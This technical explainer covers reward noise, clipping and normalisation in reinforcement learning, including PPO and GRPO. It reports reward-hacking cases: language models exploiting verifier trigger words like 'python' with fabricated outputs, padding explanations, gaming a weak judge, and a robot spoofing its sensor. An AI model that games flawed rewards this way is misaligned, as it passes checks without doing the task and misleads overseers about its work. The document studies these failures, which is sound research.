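# Reward hacking and reward noise in reinforcement learning: what clipping and bounded rewards do

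## Reward noise, reward hacking and the training runs being compared

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, that rates what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In a video game, the reward may be the change in score. For a chatbot, it usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people like, or from a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer pass or fail. All of these sources make mistakes, and the training algorithm reinforces highly rewarded behaviour whether or not it deserved the reward.

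One simple precaution is to limit the range of the rewards. Engineers clip rewards at some value, pass them through a curve that levels out, or replace a fine scale with a few grades. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error in the reward and on what counts as helping.

### A thermostat that learns

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the temperature. It usually gives probabilities, such as "at 65°F, switch on half the time", and at the start of training the switching is essentially random.

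Suppose the thermostat switches the heater on and the room passes through 65, 67, 69 and 70 degrees. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their sum, 2, is the return. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return becomes $0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54$. Language model training mostly skips the discount because a single reward covers the whole answer.

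Whether 1.54 is good depends on what the thermostat normally gets from a 65-degree start, which a network called the critic predicts. If the critic predicts 1.20, the advantage of this attempt is $1.54 - 1.20 = 0.34$, and the algorithm makes switching on at 65 degrees more likely. If it predicts 1.80, the advantage is −0.26, and the algorithm makes that action less likely.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a critic in this way. Instead of using a critic, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Under both algorithms, the policy responds to how a reward compares with a baseline, so adding 10 to every thermostat reward would change nothing once the critic had adjusted.

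### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is whatever the designer wants maximised, and usually nobody can observe it in full. The proxy reward is the signal the learner trains on. With a thermostat, for example, the people who installed it want a comfortable room, but the learner gets only a reading from one sensor on one wall. Reward noise is the difference between the reward given and the reward an error-free source would have given.

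Errors in the reward are often large or systematic, though the word "noise" suggests otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) discuss a boat-racing agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It got a high observed reward but lost every race. The researchers considered assuming that the observed reward always stays within a small distance of the true reward, but pointed out that all their examples violate this assumption.

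However, a proxy can be badly incomplete and still do no harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe in their sense, because no change of behaviour that raises the proxy total can lower the true total. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is not safe. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on this proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. A robot that switches from the second plan to the first raises the proxy total but lowers the true total.

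### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Suppose a loose wire flips one thermostat reward in ten, at random. A step in the comfortable range then gets an average reward of 0.9, and a step outside it gets 0.1. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but steps in the range still get more reward on average, and the flips average out over enough episodes. The agent can't change how often flips happen by running the heater differently.

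Suppose instead that the wire fails every night, so that all night-time rewards are 0. This error is systematic, meaning that it depends on the situation or on what the learner does. The thermostat learns nothing at night, which wastes training time, but it can't exploit the error because it can't control when night comes.

Finally, suppose the sensor hangs just above the heater. Short bursts of heat bring the sensor to 70 degrees while the room stays at 62, so the policy can produce the error itself. Random switching is enough to start the process. It produces a few bursts, the bursts earn reward, and the update makes bursts more common. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of faulty verifiers in *Checking the Checkers*. They use the word "exploitable" only for cases like this one, where a verifier wrongly rewards some feature of the response and the policy can produce that feature often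 enough for training to reinforce it.

The distinction matters a good deal in practice. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small language models on decimal sums and deliberately corrupted the verifier in different ways:

- Moderate random flips slowed learning but left final performance about the same.
- When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models dropped the format and then caught up. That error was systematic, but the policy could learn to avoid it.
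- When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off too low.
- When the magic word was "python", performance collapsed. The models took to writing code-like text with a made-up output underneath.

Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct answers was 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% with the trigger "Certainly" and 0.6% with the trigger "python". The policy did not learn to use a version of the trigger that was rewarded only half the time. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends partly on the policy and the training, so the verifier's error rate alone is not enough to predict it.

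Learned reward models make it harder to tell reward noise from reward hacking, because their errors can look random when they are not. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019 and scored possible answers with a popular reward model. Novak Djokovic got −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won a title. Jack Sock, who had not, got −18.8. Across many answers this scatter looks like noise, but the model gives the same answer the same score every time. A policy can therefore learn which correct answers score highest, and possibly which wrong answers score higher than correct ones. Viswanathan and colleagues write the reward as a term that rises with true usefulness plus an error term, and treat the error as something a policy can learn, perhaps more easily than the task.

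### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Reward hacking usually means that an agent raises a flawed proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward, or that lower it. The circling boat is the standard example. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) give a more recent one in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a language model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. Because they could compute the correct reasons exactly, they could score every explanation for its true quality while training on cruder rewards. One of these checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. Citing nearly every fact always passes that check, and the model drifted towards doing so, listing eight facts in one case where three were enough. The proxy reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

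A model can also hack its reward while improving at the task, so a rising proxy curve is hard to interpret. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models were trained on medical and science questions with a weak AI judge. Their scores from that judge rose sharply, but their scores from a panel of reference judges rose much less and then levelled off.

The other meaning of "reward hacking" comes from *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies learners whose reward is a discriminator's confidence in the right label, where the discriminator is a classifier that is still being trained. In the "reward hacking" experiment, the researchers replace the half-trained discriminator with one that has finished training. The run labelled "with reward hacking" therefore has the better reward, and the run labelled "without reward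 hacking" has the ordinary noisy one, so readers who assume the usual meaning will read the plots backwards.

"Reward hacking" has its usual meaning from here on. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the run with the finished discriminator swapped in is the clean-reward run, and the normal training run is the noisy-reward run. "Clean" is relative here because the finished discriminator is only the best available stand-in for an exact reward, which Arunkumar and colleagues had for comparison.

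### The training gap

The training gap is the difference in speed or final performance between a clean-reward run and a noisy-reward run that differ only in the source of the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a language model started at 4.82% on a set of competition maths problems. It reached 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% when the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, a training gap of 3.83 points in final accuracy. The size of the gap depends on when the runs are compared, since a noisy-reward run that is only slower shows a large gap halfway through training and almost none at the end.

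The training gap is different from the gap between proxy and true reward within a single run. In the explanation experiment, the hacked run ended with a proxy reward of 0.940 and a true reward of 0.667, a difference of 0.273. Training on the exact reward ended at 0.871 on average, about 0.20 above the hacked run's true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues call this training gap "damage".

People who propose a new reward function often show that it narrows the training gap between clean and noisy runs. A narrower gap is an improvement only if the noisy run does better than before. Suppose a clean run reaches 90% accuracy and a noisy one reaches 70%. If a new reward function changes these to 90% and 85%, the gap falls from 20 points to 5, and the noisy run, which produces the learner people will actually use, gains 15 points. If it changes them to 72% and 70%, the gap falls to 2 points, but only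 because the clean run got worse. A reward that is always 0 closes the gap completely, because neither run learns.

Any method that compresses rewards can remove information along with the noise. Li and colleagues raised the discriminator's confidence to the sixth power, which reduces the noise but also turns every confidence from 0 to 0.5 into a reward below 0.016. The learner can then hardly distinguish a hopeless attempt from a half-successful one, and it learned worse than with the plain confidence. The gap between the two curves should therefore be read alongside the curves themselves.

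### Four ways to change a reward

Take five responses with raw scores −4, −1, 0, 1 and 6. The table shows what four common transformations do to them.

| Transformation | Formula | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to the range −2 to 2 | $\min(\max(r,-2),\,2)$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Saturating, with a sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-r})$ | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.998 |
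| Normalising by mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ | $(r-\mu)/\sigma$ | −1.35 | −0.43 | −0.12 | 0.18 | 1.72 |
| Rounding to levels, thresholds at −2 and 2 | number of thresholds below $r$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clipping replaces every score outside the range with the nearest endpoint and leaves the rest unchanged. A saturating reward also has limits but approaches them gradually, so it preserves the order of the scores even where the differences become tiny. Rounding does roughly the opposite of clipping in this example, erasing the differences among the three middle scores but keeping the jumps to the outer two. With a single threshold, rounding turns any score into pass or fail.

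Normalising differs from the other methods because the result for each response depends on the other scores. If the top score were 60 instead of 6, the clipped, saturated and rounded values would stay the same to within rounding, but the normalised values would become −0.62, −0.50, −0.46, −0.42 and 2.00. The one extreme score moves the other four closer together, so the worst response and the second best would get very similar rewards. Normalising also doesn't let the designer choose a limit. The largest possible value in a group of $n$ scores is $\sqrt{n-1}$, which grows with the group, and there is no upper limit if the mean and standard deviation come from earlier batches.

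GRPO in its original form normalises rewards within each group, so someone who clips rewards before GRPO is both clipping and normalising them. The clipped scores in the table, which run from −2 to 2, would become −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41 before the policy update.

### Reward clipping and PPO's ratio clipping

PPO contains an operation that its users also call clipping, and it does a different job. After collecting a batch of experience, PPO takes several update steps on it. At each step it computes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its probability when the batch was collected, and it maximises

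$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ a small number the engineer picks.

Suppose the thermostat used to switch on at 65 degrees with probability 0.50, the advantage was 0.34, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Once the probability passes 0.60, the ratio exceeds 1.2, so the expression stops growing and this sample no longer pushes the probability up. For a negative advantage, the sample stops pushing the probability down once the ratio drops below 0.8. Lambert explains that the limit takes effect only where the policy has already moved far enough in the direction given by the advantage's sign. Everywhere else, PPO takes an ordinary step.

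None of this touches the reward. If the 0.34 came from heating the sensor instead of the room, it is still 0.34 after ratio clipping. The next batch starts again from a ratio of 1, and the push towards heating the sensor resumes. Reward clipping acts earlier, on the scores that go into the advantage. (It would not save this particular thermostat either, whose false rewards are an unremarkable 1.)

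Ratio clipping can still change how well a learner tolerates reward noise, which makes it harder to compare runs that use it with runs that don't. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained without ratio clipping and found that random reward flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the setting. When a short follow-up restored ratio clipping, the noisy run improved by about 6 points with the same level of reward noise.

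## How errors in the reward reach the policy

A faulty reward harms the policy through the update that the training algorithm computes from it. A few lines of algebra for the simplest such update are enough to distinguish the errors that average out from those that don't.

### The policy gradient with an error in the reward

Suppose a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$. Policy-gradient methods look for the change in $\theta$ that raises the expected reward fastest, which is

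$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\,\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more likely. The algorithm samples actions, multiplies each one's direction by the reward it earned, and averages. Now let the learner receive $r + e$ instead of $r$. The average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+e)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = g + \mathbb{E}\big[e\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

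If the error is independent of the action, the last term is $\mathbb{E}[e]$ times $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)]$. The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to 1, so the expected update is correct even if the error is not zero on average. If the average error does depend on the action, the last term is the gradient of the policy's expected error, and the expected update follows the gradient of the true reward plus the error.

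The thermostat makes this concrete. At 65 degrees it switches on with probability $p$, and we let $p$ be a sigmoid of a single parameter. The expected update is then

$$p(1-p)\big[(r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}}) + (b_{\text{on}} - b_{\text{off}})\big],$$

where $b$ is the average error for each action. With true rewards of 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and $p = 0.5$, the clean update is 0.25. If a bad sensor adds 1.5 on average to the reward for "off", the update becomes −0.125 and the thermostat learns to leave a cold room cold. More samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

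Zero-mean noise, by contrast, averages out over many samples. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, a single-sample estimate of the update has a standard deviation of about 2.5, ten times the size of the update itself. Averaging 100 samples reduces this to 0.25, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.025.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove the corresponding results for tasks with many steps. If the algorithm averages over $K$ runs of $H$ steps each, and every reward carries independent zero-mean noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate stays unbiased and its variance grows by at most

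$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $W^2$ is the expected size of the largest squared $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ along a run. Longer tasks and weaker discounting make the noise worse, and more runs make it better. For an error that depends on the state or the action, the expected squared distance from the true gradient has two parts. One is a variance that shrinks with $K$, and the other is the squared gradient of the expected total error, which doesn't contain $K$ at all.

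Under Timor and colleagues' bound, the best price to pay for labels per run is the one that minimises price times noise variance. If doubling the price cuts the variance to a quarter, it is better to buy the more careful labels. If it cuts the variance by only a third, it is better to buy cheap labels and spend the savings on more runs. This applies only to zero-mean noise, because extra runs can't remove bias.

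The algebra also describes a single update from a fixed policy. A real run has a limited training budget, and updates based on unlucky samples change which actions the policy takes next, so noise that is harmless in this sense can still slow a run or worsen its result.

### The critic's mistakes

In algorithms with a critic, reward errors also reach the policy through the critic, which learns from the same faulty rewards. After each step, the critic moves its prediction $V(s)$ for the current state towards a target $y = r + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state, by reducing the squared error $(y - V(s))^2$. The mean of the targets minimises this error, so with unlimited data zero-mean noise would leave the critic correct. During training, however, the critic has only recent samples, and each one shifts the prediction in proportion to the difference $y - V(s)$.

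In the earlier thermostat example, the critic predicted 1.20 and the return was 1.54, a difference of 0.34. A glitch that adds 100 to the return raises the difference to 100.34 and makes its effect on the update about 300 times as large. If the critic moves a tenth of the way to each target, its prediction jumps to about 11.2. The next return of 1.54 then gets an advantage of about −9.7, even though that return is better than usual.

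The harm depends on how the algorithm uses the critic's prediction. If $V(s)$ serves only as a baseline, the error affects every action in that state equally, so it adds variance but no bias. Some algorithms also use the critic's prediction for the next state and compute the advantage as $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an overestimate of 10 at one state then adds 9 to the advantage of every action that leads there, so an error that began as random favors those actions until training corrects the critic. PPO is less exposed because it relies mostly on long sequences of actual rewards, but critic instability also occurs in language-model training.

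Romoff, Henderson and colleagues tried to remove reward noise before it reached the critic in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained another network to predict the average immediate reward in each situation, and trained both the critic and the policy on that prediction instead of the sampled reward. In a task small enough to keep these averages in a table, averaging $N$ observations of the same situation divides the variance of the estimated reward by $N$.

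In tests with PPO on four simulated robots, the method beat the better of two baselines by an average of 176% under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4. When 40% of the rewards were replaced with random values, the average gain was 557%, but it ranged from 35% to 110% on three tasks and was 2,044% on the fourth (HalfCheetah, a running robot). Without noise, estimating the reward lowered performance by about 8%.

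### Clipping Gaussian noise and clipping rare outliers

Clipping is a much cruder remedy, and an example with two actions shows when it works. Suppose the good action has a true reward of 1, the bad action has a true reward of 0, and the rewards the learner receives are clipped to the range −1 to 1. Learning depends on how far apart the two actions' average rewards are compared with the spread of rewards for each action.

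| Error added to each reward | Clipping | Difference in averages | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 5 | none | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 5 | to [−1, 1] | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| +100 or −100, in one sample in a hundred | none | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| +100 or −100, in one sample in a hundred | to [−1, 1] | 0.99 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 7 to 10 |

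With Gaussian noise, most samples land outside the range. The bad action gets −1 or 1 about 84% of the time, each equally often. The good action gets 1 half the time and −1 about a third of the time. Clipping reduces the noise from 5 to 0.94, but it reduces the difference between the actions' average rewards by a slightly larger factor. The number of samples needed to tell the actions apart grows with the inverse square of the ratio of that difference to the noise, so the learner needs about 40% more samples than it would without clipping. Shrinking signal and noise together has much the same effect as a smaller step size, which an engineer can choose without clipping.

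With rare outliers, 99 of every 100 samples are correct, and clipping doesn't change them. It reduces the error in the remaining sample from 100 to at most 2. The ratio rises from 0.1 to about 7 for the good action and 10 for the bad one.

This depends on the clipping range fitting the true rewards. Clipping to between −10 and 10 would raise the ratio only to about 1.

Clipping can correct a bias that comes from rare, huge values. Suppose the good action always earns 1 and the bad action earns 0, except that a glitch gives the bad action +100 two times in a hundred. The bad action then averages 2, so the learner favors it. Clipping rewards at 1 lowers that average to 0.02. If the glitch instead gives the bad action a reward of 1 every time, clipping makes no difference, and both actions earn 1. Clipping therefore helps against rare, extreme errors, but noise alone is not a reason to use it.

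### What GRPO's normalisation leaves of a transformation

GRPO has no critic to mislead, but its normalisation can cancel whatever the engineer did to the rewards beforehand. If a group of responses has mean reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and we replace every reward $r$ with $cr + d$, where $c$ is positive, then

$$\frac{(cr + d) - (c\bar r + d)}{c\sigma} = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

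apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked this on frozen groups of responses and found the training coefficients unchanged.

GRPO therefore produces the same advantages if we multiply the reward by 10, rescale it from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], or subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt. An increasing transformation changes the advantages only if it is nonlinear. A sigmoid is almost linear near 0, so if all the scores in a group lie between −0.2 and 0.2, the advantages are almost the same with the sigmoid as without it. For the scores −4, −1, 0, 1 and 6, the sigmoid lowers the top response's advantage from 1.72 to 1.44 and raises the second-best response's from 0.18 to 0.67.

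Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also undo the compression from a saturating reward. For example, a sigmoid turns scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7 for four good responses into nearly equal rewards of 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. If the differences between the scores were noise, they affect the policy update as much as real differences in quality would.

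*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in language models trained to recommend films in reply to Reddit requests. One possible reward for a film is the share of human commenters who suggested it. Suppose only one response in the group names a film that anyone suggested, and only one commenter out of 40 suggested it. Dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation then gives the film the same advantage as one that all 40 had suggested. Rewards of 0 or 1 prevent this magnification, because in groups of eight the standard deviation varies by at most a factor of 1.51 between groups with mixed rewards. One run with the fractional reward diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally with the same reward and a control on the length of the lists, and the researchers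 treat the magnification as a worst case.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation avoids the problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sorts three popular algorithms by this step. GRPO divides, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO changes which groups count. Without the division, a compressed reward stays compressed, but the overall scale of the reward matters again. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division makes the advantages nearly three times smaller when only one response in a group of eight passes.

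Normalising is also no substitute for clipping. Suppose a group contains four correct responses with reward 1 and four wrong ones with reward 0, and a glitch changes one wrong response's reward to 100. After normalisation, that response has an advantage of 2.65. The correct responses get −0.36 and the other wrong ones −0.40, so GRPO discourages both almost equally. If the engineer clips rewards to [−1, 1] first, the glitched response still gets undeserved credit, but it and the correct responses each have an advantage of 0.77, while the other wrong ones get −1.29.

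Gupta and Joshi note that corrections for known error rates come after the normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO still improves on its starting policy when randomly flipped pass/fail rewards are left uncorrected, but it settles at a lower accuracy.

### Errors that depend on the state

In a task with many steps, the agent's actions affect which states it visits, so an error attached to a state becomes an error that depends on the action. Everitt and colleagues formalized this as the corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ that converts it into the reward the agent observes, $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. In most states the function changes nothing. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits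 its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. Averaging over many visits doesn't remove the error, because it is the same each time, and clipping doesn't remove it either, because 1 is within the normal range of rewards.

Without further assumptions, no learner can do well in this model. The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is $1 - \dot R(s)$, and the corruption function first flips its input back, so the observed rewards are the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it collects a true total of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror world, so an agent that does well in one does badly in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret, its shortfall from the best policy for the world it is in, is therefore at least half that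 of the worst policy. The robot cannot tell from its observations whether the shower reward is false, or whether that reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

Everitt and colleagues then added assumptions that seem to make the problem easier: some states are certainly free of corruption, only a few of the others are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high rewards. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can suffer a regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states. So can a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true one. With ten risky states, the regret is 0.9 out of a possible 1. Two corrupt states are enough to cause this, if the state that looks best is really the worst and the state that looks worst is really the best. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't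 tell us how often real sensors fail in this way.

Corrupt rewards mislead the agent because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check the reward against. It can check the reward if it also learns about the state from elsewhere, for example from a supervisor who evaluates situations the agent is not currently in. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, it is enough to observe each state's reward from one safe state, or from more than $2q$ states and take a majority vote. The agent needs this additional information about the true reward, which no transformation of the observed reward can supply.

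### Estimating the error instead of bounding it

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) assume instead that the chance of each distortion depends only on the true reward. The learner can then estimate the distortion from its own data and reverse it.

One method divides the range of rewards into equal intervals. It assumes that a distortion can move a reward to another interval but keeps its position within the interval. A confusion matrix lists the probability of each move. The learner isn't given this matrix, so it trains a "reward critic", a classifier that uses the state, the action and the next state to predict how often the observed reward falls in each interval. The learner then treats the most likely interval as the true one and shifts the observed reward into it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to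 3 in three intervals, and a true reward of 0.4 is observed as 2.4. If similar situations usually produce observed rewards in the lowest interval, the learner moves the 2.4 down two intervals and recovers 0.4 exactly.

The classifier's training loss penalises large errors more than small ones. When an ordinary classification loss was used instead, the average HalfCheetah score fell from 2,127 to 852. High rewards are rare early in training in HalfCheetah, and the researchers think the ordinary loss makes the classifier overfit to the common low rewards.

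The basic method requires the range of the rewards and the number of intervals as inputs. A general version estimates both during training. It trains several reward critics with different numbers of intervals to find the point at which finer intervals stop raising the classification loss. It takes the range from the 1st and 99th percentiles of the last 20 rounds of data, and discards older data because low rewards from early training keep the estimated range too low. Keeping all the data reduced its HalfCheetah score with undistorted rewards from 2,698 to 1,668.

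The main experiment used PPO on the same four robots as Romoff and colleagues, with 6, 10 or 16 intervals and with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the rewards moved. That makes 48 settings with 50 runs each, scored on the true reward. The basic method came first, or within 5% of first, in 44 of the 48. The best baseline, Romoff and colleagues' reward estimator, managed 11. The general version also reached 44, in a comparison that left out the methods with prior information about the distortion. These are the HalfCheetah scores that Chen and colleagues report for 16 intervals and for the hardest setting with 6:

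| Intervals | Rewards moved | Plain PPO | Reward estimator | Inverting the known matrix | General version | Basic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 2,391 | 2,529 | 2,379 | 2,567 | 2,513 |
| 16 | 30% | 1,815 | 2,152 | 1,887 | 2,554 | 2,443 |
| 16 | 50% | 834 | 1,187 | 946 | 2,496 | 2,345 |
| 16 | 70% | 165 | 164 | 184 | 2,054 | 2,250 |
| 6 | 70% | −99 | −152 | −139 | 540 | −3 |

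Standard errors are mostly between 100 and 150 points, so the two versions are close to tied in the first row but not in the next three. With undistorted rewards, plain PPO scored 2,621 and the general version 2,698. The training gap at 50% moved is therefore about 1,790 points for plain PPO and about 200 for the general version. The gap is smaller for the general version because it scored higher with noisy rewards.

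The method fails in the last row. When 70% of the rewards are spread unevenly over only five wrong intervals, a wrong interval can turn up more often than the right one. The reward critic would then move rewards to that wrong interval, which is probably what happened here.

Inverting the known matrix does surprisingly badly, given that the method starts with the exact error probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest that it does worse because it uses only the observed reward and ignores the state and the action. It also has a scaling factor that nobody can tune without the true rewards.

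Chen and colleagues found that the reward estimator performed much less well than Romoff and colleagues had reported. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 2, several times what Romoff and colleagues had used, the estimator beat plain PPO by 5% on HalfCheetah and did worse than plain PPO on Reacher, a robot-arm task. The two teams used different PPO code and Chen and colleagues trained for twice as long, so the size of the original gains may depend a good deal on the set-up.

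Plain PPO scored about as well on HalfCheetah with this Gaussian noise as without it, as expected if zero-mean noise adds only variance. Moving rewards between intervals is not zero-mean, because a reward at the top of the range can only move down and one at the bottom can only move up. This brings the rewards for good and bad behaviour closer together. A little of this noise can still help. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, plain PPO scored 2,123 with clean rewards and about 2,700 with 10% of them moved, perhaps because the noise made it explore more.

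All of these distortions were artificial and fit the assumption that the error depends only on the true reward. The example of the robot in the shower doesn't fit that assumption. The robot observes a reward of 1 on every visit, so a reward critic would learn that 1 is the usual reward for standing in the shower and would not correct it.

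## Rewards from a model that learns alongside the policy

The reward errors described so far stayed the same throughout training. For example, the shower short-circuits the house robot's sensor on every visit. In many systems, however, the reward comes from a neural network that is still learning from data the policy collects. Its errors then change during training, in ways that depend on what the policy does.

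Li and colleagues call this arrangement internally rewarded reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, the policy moves a small window over a cluttered image, and a classifier predicts the digit in the image from the parts the window has covered. The reward reflects the classifier's confidence in the right digit. An untrained classifier is about as confident when the window is over clutter as when it is over the digit, so the reward doesn't indicate where the window should move. The policy keeps placing the window over clutter, the classifier learns little from it, and the rewards stay uninformative.

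Training can still escape this loop, because a randomly moving window sometimes lands on the digit, and the classifier learns a little each time. To speed this up, some researchers train the two networks in stages, start with easy examples, or have the policy imitate demonstrations first. These methods all require extra data or design work.

### One training cycle in skill discovery

The loop is easiest to follow in unsupervised skill discovery, where an agent has no task and has to learn as many distinguishable behaviours, or skills, as it can. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, use a grid world called Four Rooms, which has 104 squares. One training cycle goes like this:

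1. The program draws one of 128 skill labels at random, say label 37.
2. The policy receives the label as an input and takes 20 steps from the top left corner.
3. The discriminator receives the final square and outputs a probability for each of the 128 labels.
4. The program computes the reward $r = \log q(z \mid \tau) - \log p(z)$. Here $z$ is the label, $\tau$ the trajectory, $q$ the discriminator's probability for label 37, and $p(z) = 1/128$ the chance of drawing it.
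5. The policy learns from the reward, and the discriminator learns from the correct pairing of the final square with label 37.

With logarithms to base 2, the second term adds 7 bits. A discriminator that gives every label the same probability produces a reward of 0. If the discriminator gives label 37 a probability of one half, the reward is 6 bits, and a probability of 1 gives the maximum of 7 bits. The reward has no lower limit. A probability of 1 in 10,000 gives about −6.3 bits.

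Raising 2 to the power of the average reward gives the effective number of skills, so an average of 5 bits corresponds to 32 skills. The reward is high when different labels lead to different squares and the discriminator has learned which label leads to which square. Neither is true early in training. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) describes how a robot's policy at this stage behaves similarly under different labels, so the discriminator cannot distinguish them and the reward contains no information that would help the policy vary its behaviour.

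### Where the logarithm comes from

The reward is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much the trajectory reveals about the label:

$$I(z;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \tau) - \log p(z)\big].$$

It is 0 if the label doesn't affect what the agent does, and 7 bits if the label can always be identified from the trajectory. The exact probability $p(z \mid \tau)$ depends on how often the current policy produces that trajectory under each label, which is unknown, so the discriminator's estimate $q$ replaces it.

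The reward noise is therefore $\log q(z \mid \tau) - \log p(z \mid \tau)$. Averaged over the labels that could have led to a given trajectory, it comes to

$$\sum_z p(z \mid \tau)\,\big[\log q(z \mid \tau) - \log p(z \mid \tau)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid \tau)\big) \le 0.$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. So the average reward is a lower bound, known as the Barber–Agakov bound, on the mutual information. Training the policy raises the bound, and training the discriminator brings it closer to the mutual information.

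The inequality also means this noise does not average out. Wherever the discriminator is wrong, the reward is too low on average, by an amount that depends on where the agent went. Only a better discriminator removes the error, and the discriminator improves only on squares that the agent visits.

### Pessimistic exploration and DISDAIN

Suppose label 37 takes the agent into the second room for the first time. No other label leads there, so an error-free discriminator would give the full 7 bits. The actual discriminator has never trained on that square and may assign every label the same probability, which gives a reward of 0. The agent gets 6 bits on a familiar square in the first room that label 37 shares equally with one other label. The policy therefore learns to stay in the first room, and the discriminator never gets the data that would correct its mistake. Strouse and colleagues call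 this problem pessimistic exploration.

A low reward can have two causes here. Several labels may lead to the same square, and then no amount of data would let the discriminator tell them apart (aleatoric uncertainty). Or the discriminator may lack data about the square (epistemic uncertainty), in which case the agent should go back there.

To separate them, Strouse and colleagues train several discriminators from different random starting points and pay the policy a bonus where they disagree. They call the method DISDAIN, for discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward. With $N$ discriminators $q_1, \dots, q_N$, the bonus is

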